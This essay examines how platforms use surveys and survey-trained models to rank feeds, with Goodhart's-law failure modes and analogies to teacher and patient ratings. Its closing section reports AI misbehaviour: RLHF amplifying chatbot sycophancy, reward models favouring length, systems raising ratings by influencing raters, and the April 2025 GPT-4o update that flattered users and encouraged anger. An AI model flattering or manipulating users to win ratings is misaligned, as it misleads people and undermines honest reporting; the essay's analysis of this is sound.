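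This is a serious problem for comparing the users of two apps, who may differ in age, income and how they use the scale. It is less serious in a randomised experiment, where each group should contain about the same mix of Annas and Bens. But a product could also change how its users apply the scale. Someone who spends an hour a day looking at other people's holidays on Instagram may come to rate a good life as a 6. If they leave Instagram and rate the same life a 7, they may be happier, or they may just be using the scale differently because they have stopped comparing their life with other people's. Asking the calibration questions again at the end of the experiment would help to distinguish between the two.

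### Users who would prefer that nobody had the product

Even a perfect scale would leave out something that matters to users. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want for leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and real payments could depend on the answers. If everyone else stayed on the platform, the average TikTok user wanted $59 and the average Instagram user wanted $47. By the usual economic standard, both products were valuable to their users.

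The researchers then asked students how they would value having all participants at their university leave the platform together for a month. On average, TikTok users were willing to pay $28 for this, and Instagram users $10. Many of them used the product because others did, and would have preferred that nobody had it. They had never experienced such a month and may have misjudged it, but their answers suggest that much of the payment they wanted for quitting alone was for being left out.

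Suppose a student would rate her life 6 out of 10 with Instagram, 5 if she alone left, and 7 if all her friends left too. A satisfaction survey would record the 6. An experiment that paid her to leave would record a fall to 5, and the researchers would conclude that Instagram is good for her. Neither would show that she'd be happier if she and her friends all left, because her friends are still on Instagram in both cases.

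## What does a model trained on survey answers learn?

Platforms can use survey answers about single videos to decide which video to show next, which they can't do with wellbeing questionnaires. But they have so few of these answers that their ranking software almost always relies on predictions from a model trained on them. The model predicts how a user would answer a survey about an item nobody asked about. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, five of the seven platforms said they were already using item-level surveys, and several had built models to predict the answers.

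### Meta's interest model, step by step

In January 2026, Meta described how it had built such a model for Facebook Reels, called the User True Interest Survey model. It works like this:

1. Every day, Meta randomly picks some viewing sessions and asks "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5.
2. It weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied.
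3. It reduces each answer to a yes or a no.
4. A small model learns to predict the yes or no. Its main inputs are predictions that the ranking system has already made about the same user and video, such as the chance of a like. Engineers added further inputs describing the user's behaviour and the video's content.
5. The ranking formula gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted chance of a yes, and demotes those with a low one.

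Reducing the answers to yes or no makes training easier and removes some noise, but it discards information. If 4 and 5 both count as a yes, a video with a 90% chance of a 4 scores higher than one with an 80% chance of a 5, although many people would prefer the second.

Meta also uses the survey model's predictions earlier, when the software gathers candidate videos. At that stage, it trains other models to reproduce those predictions, so these models learn from predicted survey answers instead of actual ones.

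In the underlying paper's abstract, Lv, Hogg and colleagues explain what was wrong with Meta's older method, which inferred people's interests from the groups of topics they had engaged with (*Wednesday Poster Session*, RecSys conference on recommender systems, 2025). If the software shows someone a lot of football, they will watch some of it, and the method will then infer that they like football and the software will show them more. A survey can interrupt this loop, because a person can watch a football clip and still say it doesn't match their interests. But the survey only covers videos the software has shown, so it can't reveal someone's interest in pottery if they are never shown pottery videos.

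### How good are the guesses?

Meta compared the model's predictions with real survey answers, and did the same for the older rule.

| Measure | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all guesses that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches that were found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The three figures in each column are consistent only if about 39% of the answers were "yes". Guessing "no" for every video would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, more often than the older rule. The new model is about 11 points more accurate than that guess.

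Always guessing "no" would be useless for ranking, though, and the survey model does much better at that task. Out of 1,000 answers, about 393 would be yes. The older rule would find 178 of those and wrongly predict yes for another 191. The survey model would find 260 and wrongly predict yes for 151.

Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. If these are relative changes and 39% of ratings were high initially, the share rose to about 41%, or about two more high ratings in every 100.

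### What engagement predictions leave out

A model can only distinguish between videos that differ in its inputs. Suppose the ranking system predicts that a user has a 60% chance of finishing a guide to fixing a radiator and a 3% chance of liking it, and predicts the same for a video of a fight in a car park. A survey model whose only inputs are those predictions must give both videos the same score. If 70% of such viewers would say yes to the guide and 30% to the fight, the model might predict 50% for each. It has learned only the part of the answer that engagement already predicts, and it can't distinguish the rest from noise.

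Such a model can still be useful, because the survey answers change how much each prediction counts. The model that Bakhshi and colleagues built for Meta's "likely to return" question is a logistic regression, which has roughly this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(skip) + …

Here p is the chance of a positive answer, and training on the survey answers sets b and the weights. In the earlier feed example, a provocative post outranked a holiday photo because staff had weighted comments ten times as heavily as likes. If likes are associated with positive survey answers and comments aren't, the survey model will put the photo first, even though it has no new information about either post. This is an improvement because staff otherwise have to set the weights by judgment or long experiments.

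Both of Meta's models also use other inputs, including information about the content, so they can learn something that engagement predictions miss. It is hard to tell how much. The test of the interest model compared it with a rule based on topics, but a comparison with the ordinary ranking score would show more clearly what the survey added.

If Bakhshi and colleagues are right that their survey answers are largely independent of engagement, the model can't predict the answers well from engagement predictions and has to rely on its other inputs. About 80% of the videos it boosts would get a positive answer, which would be impressive if only half of all answers were positive, but not if 75% were.

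At TikTok, Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict survey answers, such as "I don't like it" or a complaint that a video was sexual, from information about the user, the video and its creator. Two videos with the same expected watch time can therefore get different scores. The team found that the most important inputs for one part of the network were language, region and device. These mostly describe the user, so they don't change from one candidate video to the next. Knowing that people in one country complain more often helps to order one person's feed only if the model also learns which videos those people complain about. The team designed this part of the network to learn such combinations.

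### What can a correlation of 0.2 achieve?

One platform at the workshop reported that its models' predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though some did better. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for, which here is 4%. Using the predictions instead of guessing the average every time makes the typical error only about 2% smaller.

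Inexact predictions can still improve a ranking, because it only has to put better videos ahead of worse ones slightly more often than before. If predictions and answers follow a normal distribution, a model with a correlation of 0.2 picks the better of two random videos about 56% of the time. Over a million such choices, it would make about 64,000 more correct ones than random guessing.

The gain is larger when there are many videos to choose from. If a platform picks the ten videos with the highest predictions out of 500, those predictions will average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Survey answers about those videos should then average about 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48 standard deviations above the mean, or about half a point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1. In practice the gain would be much smaller, because platforms give the survey prediction only a modest weight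 and the other parts of the formula may already favour the same videos.

The correlation also understates how well the model predicts people's steadier opinions, because single answers are noisy. If the answers have a reliability of 0.64, as in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.2 with the recorded answers would correspond to a correlation of 0.25 with noise-free answers.

The correlation of 0.2 can also overstate how well the model ranks videos. Suppose Anna gives nearly every video a 5 and Ben gives nearly every video a 3. A model that has learned only this will predict their answers quite well, but it can't rank the videos for either of them. Ranking depends on the correlation across videos for the same person, which could be lower than 0.2.

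A large number of rankings doesn't cancel out every error. Several platforms told the workshop that the same model performed differently for different users, or for different content, such as cats and politics. If a model overrates political videos for people over 60, it will repeat that mistake however many rankings it makes. Those platforms thought they might need to collect extra survey answers where the model was weak.

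Meta's offline figures imply a correlation of about 0.41 between the interest model's yes-or-no guesses and the answers, so the guesses account for about 17% of the variation in the answers. This suggests that correlations above 0.2 are possible, but it doesn't show that Meta's model is twice as good as the other platform's, because the question and the scale were different.

### When the same survey trains and tests the model

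Meta's model learned to predict how people would rate videos in a survey, so the 5.4% rise in high ratings shows that it works as intended. The rise is weaker evidence that people saw more valuable videos.

Suppose the answers about interests equally reflect how much a person values a video and how familiar its topic is. The table shows three models that each raise the average survey score by two points.

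| What the model learned to predict | Change in value | Change in familiarity | Change in survey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Both | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Familiarity | 0 | +2 | +2 |

The company sees only the last column. Testing the model on answers kept out of training doesn't solve this, because familiarity affects those answers in the same way. The test measures how well the model predicts survey answers, but not whether those answers reflect value. Familiarity may also be easier to predict than value, because a user's history shows what they have watched but not what they were glad to have watched. The problem gets worse as the platform optimises harder for the predicted answers.

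A better test uses a measure that the model wasn't trained on. Meta's 5.2% rise in engagement doesn't help much, because the model's main inputs are predictions of engagement, and favouring videos with high predicted engagement should raise engagement. The fall in rule violations is more independent of the survey, but small.

TikTok's results are stronger in this respect. After it launched its survey model, survey complaints about inappropriate videos fell by 2.06%, reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The model was trained on survey answers, not on reports or dislikes, which can also come from people who never answer surveys. The results therefore suggest that it learned to avoid videos people object to, though people could still waste time on a feed with fewer of those videos.

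### Facebook's tests of political posts

The best-known evidence that survey-trained models do some good comes from a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020. Ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey cut views of misinformation by 12%. The survey had no question about whether posts were true, so this result measures something other than the answers the model was trained to predict.

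It is less clear why misinformation fell. One explanation is that people recognise worthless political posts when asked, even if they comment on them. Another is that the survey predictions diluted the influence of engagement. If engagement had been pushing false stories up the feed, almost any other signal might have reduced them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that half of Facebook's most-engaged-with posts about the 2016 American election were misinformation. In 2021, Facebook stopped boosting political posts for their predicted comments and shares.

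Facebook could have separated these explanations with a third group of users, whose feeds gave less weight to engagement but didn't use the survey. If misinformation had fallen by 12% there too, little of the drop would be due to the survey answers. Fifteen days is also too short to show whether publishers would have found new ways to score well.

In a different test, reported in 2022, Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used the surveys only to check the results. People gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but adding predicted dislikes to the ranking improved several measures:

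| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| "Worth your time" | +3.3% |
| "Helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| "Leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

The model here wasn't trained on survey answers, so the higher survey scores can't come from it learning the quirks of the questions. The results support using surveys to check a ranking system. They also show that a platform can improve its survey scores without training on the answers, which matters when answers are scarce.

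Evidence on retention is more mixed. Several platforms at the workshop had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but others had none. The result depended on the question's wording and on how the platform defined retention.

### Kuaishou's training methods

In *SAQRec*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) at Kuaishou used survey answers to train the recommendation model itself, rather than just adding a survey score at the end of ranking. They first trained a model to fill in missing questionnaire answers, weighting the recorded ones to correct for who replies. They then trained the recommendation model to predict both clicks and these filled-in answers. They compared this to chatbot training, in which one model learns from people's ratings and then scores another model's output.

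Zhang and colleagues argue that questionnaires reveal "true preferences" better than likes do. People can see how many others have liked a video and may follow the crowd, but they can't see other people's questionnaire answers. A questionnaire also lets people say they are dissatisfied. These are good reasons to trust the answers more than likes, but they don't show that the answers are true. They also describe the primary goal of recommendation models as increasing engagement, specifically clicks, and suggest that questionnaires could help.

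Li and colleagues objected that a separately trained model can't keep up with new answers. In their 2026 method, the ranking model learns from questionnaires continuously, along with clicks and watch time. The difficulty is that for every answer there are thousands of views, so ordinary training would let behaviour drown out the survey. The method deals with this in three steps:

- *A separate set of weights.* The team added small matrices to the ranking network, using a technique called LoRA. If a layer has a million weights in a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, two added matrices of 1,000 × 8 and 8 × 1,000 have only 16,000 between them. Questionnaire answers train these added weights and behaviour trains the original ones.
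- *A satisfaction score.* A second branch of the network uses the added weights to score videos. It learns from pairs, trying to score a video that got a "Satisfied" above one that got a "Dissatisfied".
- *A push on the main ranking.* A further loss trains the main branch, whose scores decide what people see, to separate the same pairs.

The last step adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of responses that people have compared:

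loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(y⁺ / s⁺) − log(y⁻ / s⁻)])

Here y is the main branch's score, s is the satisfaction branch's score, and the plus and minus signs mark the satisfying and dissatisfying videos. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the satisfaction branch scores the two videos 0.8 and 0.2 and the main branch scores both 0.5, the loss is about 0.76. If the main branch also scores them 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.69, so training pushes the main branch in that direction.

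Giving this loss more weight improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse, even when judged by questionnaire answers. Li and colleagues suggest that too much weight on the questionnaires weakens what the model learns from behaviour. If so, a model trained only on the scarce answers would predict them less well than one that also learns from behaviour.

A seven-day live test in two parts of the app gave these changes:

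| Measure | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

The last two rows come from the same questionnaire that trained the model. Li and colleagues take the longer time in the app as a sign of sustained value, but a week is short, and people can stay longer because they find it hard to stop. The team based its question on Kahneman's idea of experienced utility, so even a perfect model of the answers would predict how satisfying a video feels at the time and could miss what the viewer thinks of it the next day.

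### Using questionnaires to check behaviour

Clicks, likes and watch time often disagree. A viewer may watch a long argument to the end without liking it, and like a friend's clip after three seconds. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, proposed a way for Kuaishou's ranking model to learn from such conflicts. For each video, the model predicts a satisfaction score, μ, and an uncertainty, σ², which is trained to be higher when the behavioural signals disagree. The probability that video A should rank above video B is

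P(A above B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ²_A + σ²_B))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a number. If the scores are 2 and 1 and each uncertainty is 0.5, the probability is 84%. If each uncertainty is 2, it falls to 69%. During training, the model gives more weight to pairs with high uncertainty, because Shao and colleagues think behaviour is most misleading there.

The method itself doesn't need questionnaire answers, but the researchers used them as "approximate ground-truth" to test it. When they added it to Li and colleagues' model, the share of cases in which a satisfying video came first rose from 48.5% to 53.1%. In live tests, however, their "user satisfaction" metrics all measured behaviour, such as watch time, likes and retention, so they could rise without any user saying they were more satisfied. *DrEM* (2026), which builds on the same Kuaishou model, uses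 the term in the same way.

Shao and colleagues also checked whether the model's uncertainty is higher where behaviour misrepresents satisfaction. Across 3 million samples, uncertainty correlated at 0.65 with the gap between the rankings implied by behaviour and by questionnaires. This supports their theory, but part of the correlation may come from how the gap is calculated. If four of eight behavioural signals favour video A and the other four favour video B, they average one half, so the gap is one half whichever video the user preferred. If all eight favour A, the gap is zero if the questionnaire also favours A and one if it favours B.

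We would therefore expect a positive correlation if questionnaires usually agree with behaviour when the signals are unanimous. When the signals are split, giving the pair more weight doesn't reveal which video was better. With a four-to-four split, it only pushes the model harder towards a tie, and breaking the tie still requires a questionnaire answer or some other information.

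## What happens when survey scores become the target?

A model that predicts survey answers only roughly can still improve a feed, but if a platform relies on it heavily, the predicted scores may keep rising after the videos have stopped getting better. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. In regressional failure, selecting for high scores also selects for errors in the scores. In extremal failure, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the old link no longer holds. In causal failure, the optimiser changes the score without improving what it was supposed to measure. In adversarial failure, other people exploit the score for their own ends.

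### Choosing the errors along with the value

The regressional failure needs only a score that isn't exact, like a click rate that reflects the thumbnail as well as the video:

predicted score = value + error

Suppose that predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with value, as one platform's predictions did with survey answers, and that both are normally distributed. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the top-scoring video would be.

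| Videos to choose from | Its predicted score | Its expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.97 |

The highest-scoring of 1,000 videos looks exceptional but is usually only a bit better than average, and about a quarter of the time it is worse than average. The expected value still rises in every row. With errors like these, a platform that chooses more strictly will get worse videos than it expects, but its users will still be better off than if it chose at random.

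Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no inexact measure can avoid this failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems with AI systems that are part of the world they act in, describes it as the easiest of the four failures to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The correction moves each score towards the average, with the least certain scores moving furthest.

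Suppose videos have an average rating of 4.2, their true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, and individual answers to one video have a standard deviation of 1. A video with five answers averaging 4.8 gets a corrected score of 4.3, while one with 500 answers averaging 4.6 gets 4.58 and moves ahead of it. If all the scores are equally uncertain, though, the correction makes the platform's expectations more realistic but doesn't change the videos' ranking.

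### A few very large errors

The table above depends on errors being normally distributed, which makes huge errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same equation to study what happens when huge errors are more common. With normal errors, the paper finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of value, enormous errors are much more common than enormous differences in value, and a higher score can then go with a lower value among the top-scoring items.

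A simpler example shows why choosing more strictly can backfire. Some people play hours of rain sounds while they sleep, and a model might predict great satisfaction from the long watch time. Suppose one video in 1,000 gets an extremely high score through this kind of error, but these videos are only average in value. For the other videos, predictions still correlate with value at 0.2.

| Share of videos the platform chooses | Average value with no such videos | Average value with one in 1,000 |
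|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Top 1% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.67 | 0 |

A platform that chooses the top 0.1% gets only rain sounds. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. If the misjudged videos scored five standard deviations above average, they would lower the overall correlation only from 0.200 to about 0.197. The platform would have to survey people separately about the videos with the highest predictions.

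### Beyond the range of the survey

A model can also be accurate for the videos and feeds that people were surveyed about, but fail when the platform uses it to build something different. In a made-up example, the average rating is 3.00 from people whose feeds contain no cookery videos, 3.18 from those with 10% cookery, and 3.30 from those with 20%. A straight line fits these points closely and predicts a rating of 4.5 for an all-cookery feed. But ratings might peak at 3.4 when 40% of the feed is cookery, then fall to 2.5 at 100% because people get bored.

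Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the model is too simple and its error is too small to notice in the range where the data came from. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where even a model that is exact in the observed range fails because the relationship itself changes. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A five-point scale is similarly limited because many viewers already give a 5 to anything decent.

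*Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the system's behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger. So even if a small weight on survey predictions tests well, a large weight may not work.

New survey answers give platforms some protection. Meta collects them every day, so if its ranking filled feeds with cookery, the surveys would show that people were bored. The model could learn from those answers if its inputs included how much cookery each person had already seen. This works better for a gradual change that affects millions of people than for a rare kind of video that hardly anyone is asked about.

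### Raising the answer without raising its cause

Ratings and value can also correlate because a third factor causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives the example of answers that are both longer and better because they contain more information. A model trained on ratings may learn to reward length, and optimising for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

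Something similar could happen with chapter headings in how-to videos. Careful creators may both add headings and explain things well, so a model trained on survey answers would predict that viewers will find videos with headings worth their time. If the platform then added headings to every video automatically, the predictions would rise, but confusing explanations would be no clearer. The platform could test whether headings help by adding them to a random half of its videos and surveying viewers of both halves. Checking the model against existing answers wouldn't answer that question, because in those answers headings do go with better videos.

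The most direct version is metric manipulation, Manheim and Garrabrant's term for changing the measure itself. Their example is a teacher who alters grades, which doesn't help anyone learn. A product team could do this by making the "Satisfied" button larger or by asking the survey question only after funny clips. A system might also raise its ratings by influencing the person who gives them, a particular concern with chatbots.

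### When other people learn how the score works

So far only the platform has been optimising, but creators, advertisers and employees also respond to scores. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim and Garrabrant describe this with two equations, which for a platform and a creator would be

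platform's score = value to viewers + X

creator's measure = creator's profit × X

where X is anything that raises the score without making the video more valuable. Suppose X is a warm thank-you at the end. A creator who sells diet pills puts it in the videos that sell the most pills and leaves it out of the others. This gains him nothing until the platform starts promoting videos by their score, and then it promotes his sales pitches ahead of his other videos. The platform is now partly selecting for pill sales, although its formula doesn't mention them.

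Surveys are harder to exploit than clicks because few viewers get one, and a creator can't tell which viewers do. However, the creator may not need to influence any answers. It could be enough to learn which likes, comments or features the model associates with good answers, and then produce more of those.

Rewards increase the pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effect" for cases where an incentive leads people to pursue the measure in a way that harms the goal. The name comes from a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the payment.

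Staff whose pay depends on a survey can ask customers for top marks. Suppose one car salesman satisfies 70% of his buyers and another satisfies 50%. The second tells all his buyers that anything less than full marks counts as a failure, and half of the dissatisfied ones give him full marks. He now scores 75% and wins the bonus. If the first salesman does the same, he scores 85%. The ranking is correct again, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 10, and the average score has risen from 60% to 80% without anyone being more satisfied.

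### Ranking Twitter by what people said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how a feed would change if its posts were chosen using people's stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, some of whom took part up to four times. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed.

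Participants then saw all the posts in random order. They reported what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it when they used Twitter (yes, no or indifferent). For political posts, they also judged how partisan the post was and whether it was hostile to either side.

Twitter's engagement ranking showed people angrier posts. Among political posts, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. People said they didn't want 22% of the political posts in the engagement ranking, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. Across all posts, they slightly preferred Twitter's selection, wanting 65% of its posts and 63% of those in the chronological feed. The company's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on Twitter with the engagement ranking, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they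 wanted.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* finds that the feed amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. The paper suggests this may happen because users reply to argue with these posts and the ranking software then shows the posts more, but it hasn't tested whether the replies cause the amplification.

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on the survey answers. From each person's 20 or so posts, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. They also tried a variant that broke ties by hostility towards political opponents. The table compares these feeds with the chronological one, in standard deviations.

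| Measure | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, less hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the posts | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
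| Whether people wanted such posts | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The large gains in the last row were guaranteed because the researchers chose the posts using the same answers that the row reports. The other rows are more informative. The stated-preference feed contained much less anger than Twitter's ranking, though slightly more than the chronological feed, and it made people considerably happier.

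The falls in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing people fewer posts from the other political side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, at 33% of political posts, compared with 34% in Twitter's ranking. Readers' opinions of the other side didn't improve significantly.

Whether this is a failure of the survey is debatable. If people still want to read attacks on their opponents after careful thought, the answers measured their preferences correctly, and the harm falls on everyone else. If they would be embarrassed by that preference on reflection, the answers missed what they value. The study can't distinguish between these cases. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. They contrast their result with research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference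 showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did.

The variant feed halved the share of political posts that attacked opponents, to 17%, while giving people just as many posts they wanted. Milli and colleagues scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, then subtracted half a point from hostile posts. A hostile post that someone wanted therefore still ranked above any post they were indifferent to, and hostility only broke ties between posts with the same answer. The researchers, not the users, chose this tie-breaker. The method worked because people wanted about 13 of their 20 posts and the feed had only ten places to fill.

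A real feed would probably change less, because the simulation used people's actual answers and a platform would have to predict them. A model whose predictions correlated with those answers at 0.2 would achieve only about a fifth of the gain in wanted posts. But a platform could choose from far more than 20 posts, including polite ones from the other side, whereas Twitter's engagement ranking had already picked half of the posts in the study. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

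The simulation couldn't show how people would respond to the new ranking, because the posts already existed. If Twitter ranked by stated preference, political writers might learn that they could safely insult their readers' opponents as long as they never criticised their readers.

### Students' ratings of their teachers

Many American universities have long used students' ratings when deciding which teachers to promote. It is usually hard to tell whether the ratings identify good teachers, because students choose their own courses and teachers set their own exams. Carrell and West (2010) avoided both problems in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* by studying the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random.

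Carrell and West had data on 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007. Everyone taking introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams, and each teacher marked one question for all the students. Students then had to take more advanced courses, such as engineering, that relied on what they had learned. The researchers could therefore estimate how much each calculus teacher improved students' results in that course and in later ones. They ranked the teachers on both measures and on students' ratings.

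| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Students' ratings and results in calculus | 0.36 |
| Students' ratings and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Results in calculus and results in later courses | −0.68 |

Teachers got better ratings when their students did well in calculus, but worse ratings when their students did well later. The teacher who ranked last for later results came sixth in the ratings. Students of more experienced teachers tended to do worse in calculus and better later.

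Generous marking can't explain this, since teachers had almost no control over their students' marks. But all the teachers received the exam in advance, so they could concentrate on what it covered. Carrell and West think some did this at the expense of deeper understanding. Students probably noticed they were doing well, but they couldn't yet know how they would cope with engineering. A survey given right after a video has the same limitation if the video's benefit comes later.

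Having a calculus teacher who was one standard deviation better improved results by only about 5% of a standard deviation, both at the time and later. The direct estimate of the link between a teacher's effects on calculus and on later courses was negative but not statistically significant, so the correlation of −0.68 is less certain than it looks. In a 2008 version that covered more subjects, Carrell and West concluded only that ratings predicted later results poorly.

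The study also doesn't compare periods when ratings mattered for promotion with periods when they didn't, so it can't show that using the ratings made them worse. But it does suggest that a university promoting the most popular calculus teachers could end up with students who know less calculus a year later.

### Satisfied patients

American health insurers use patient surveys to evaluate doctors and help set their pay. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) examined whether satisfied patients had better outcomes, using a national survey of 51,946 adults. Patients rated their care overall and reported how often their doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The table compares the most and least satisfied quarters of patients, after adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier spending and other differences.

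| Outcome | Difference for the most satisfied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Health spending in the following year | +8.8% | +1.6% to +16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | +9.1% | +2.3% to +16.4% |
| Odds of a hospital stay | +12% | +2% to +23% |
| Odds of an emergency visit | −8% | −16% to 0% |
| Risk of death (followed for 3.9 years on average) | +26% | +5% to +53% |

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments with little or no medical benefit, some of which do harm. Other studies they cite partly support this, finding that patients often ask for such services, that doctors often agree, and that patients are more satisfied when doctors agree.

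But the study was observational. Seriously ill people may depend on their doctors more, and appreciate them more, in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. Fenton and colleagues reply that the most satisfied patients reported better health on average, and that their excess risk of death grew to 44% when the analysis excluded people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases. They accept that some people may be inclined both to express satisfaction and to seek more treatment.

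The size of the effect on deaths is another reason for doubt. The physician Brenda Sirovich, quoted in the MetaFilter post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, pointed out that it far exceeded the effects on more immediate outcomes, such as the 12% effect on hospital stays. If unnecessary treatment caused the deaths, a fairly small amount of extra care would have to be remarkably dangerous. An unmeasured difference between the groups seems at least as likely an explanation. The results on cost are easier to believe, since patients who get more tests and drugs cost more.

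Even a sound link between satisfaction and death wouldn't show what happens when satisfaction becomes a target, because the study didn't record whether each patient's doctor was paid for good ratings. Fenton and colleagues cite a more relevant finding, that doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to provide optional services, such as advanced scans for new lower back pain. But these doctors may differ from others in ways besides pay. Doctors can also refuse a scan and keep patients satisfied by discussing their worries with them, though this makes appointments longer.

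## What have chatbots trained on user ratings shown?

Training a chatbot on its users' ratings can reward it for agreeing with them, much as doctors who agree to an unnecessary scan may get better ratings than doctors who refuse.

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is in effect a one-question survey. As with surveys about videos, only some people respond, and they usually do so right away. Companies also show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better.

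### From a rating to a reward

A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns to predict text and then to imitate good replies. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies that are each given a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. People can't rate every practice reply, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer, just as a survey-trained model does on a video platform.

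Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how comparisons become rewards. The standard method looks for rewards that fit this equation:

share of people who prefer reply A to reply B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

As in Kuaishou's formula, σ always gives a number between 0 and 1. If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, A's reward is about 0.4 higher than B's. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so developers need a different method for it, such as predicting the chance that a reply gets a thumbs-up.

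Ideally, training then changes the chance of each reply like this:

new chance ∝ old chance × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose users make a factual mistake, and the model initially agrees with it in 20% of replies and corrects it in the rest. The table shows how often the model would agree after training, if all the agreeing replies have one reward and all the corrections another.

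| Strength (β) | If 60% of raters prefer agreement | If 60% of raters prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

A mild preference among raters, good or bad, can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. The effect is much smaller if the model almost never agreed with the mistake initially. For example, a strength of 5 would raise the share from 0.1% to only 0.8%.

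Chatbots also differ from video feeds because they write each reply for one person, who may just have explained what they believe and hope to hear. YouTube's software chooses among existing videos. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to check his business plan. The chatbot could point out that he has underestimated his rent, or it could praise the plan without mentioning the error, which would make him more confident in both the plan and the chatbot. Since he wouldn't know about the error, he may well rate the praise higher than he would have rated the correction.

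### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. The model also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

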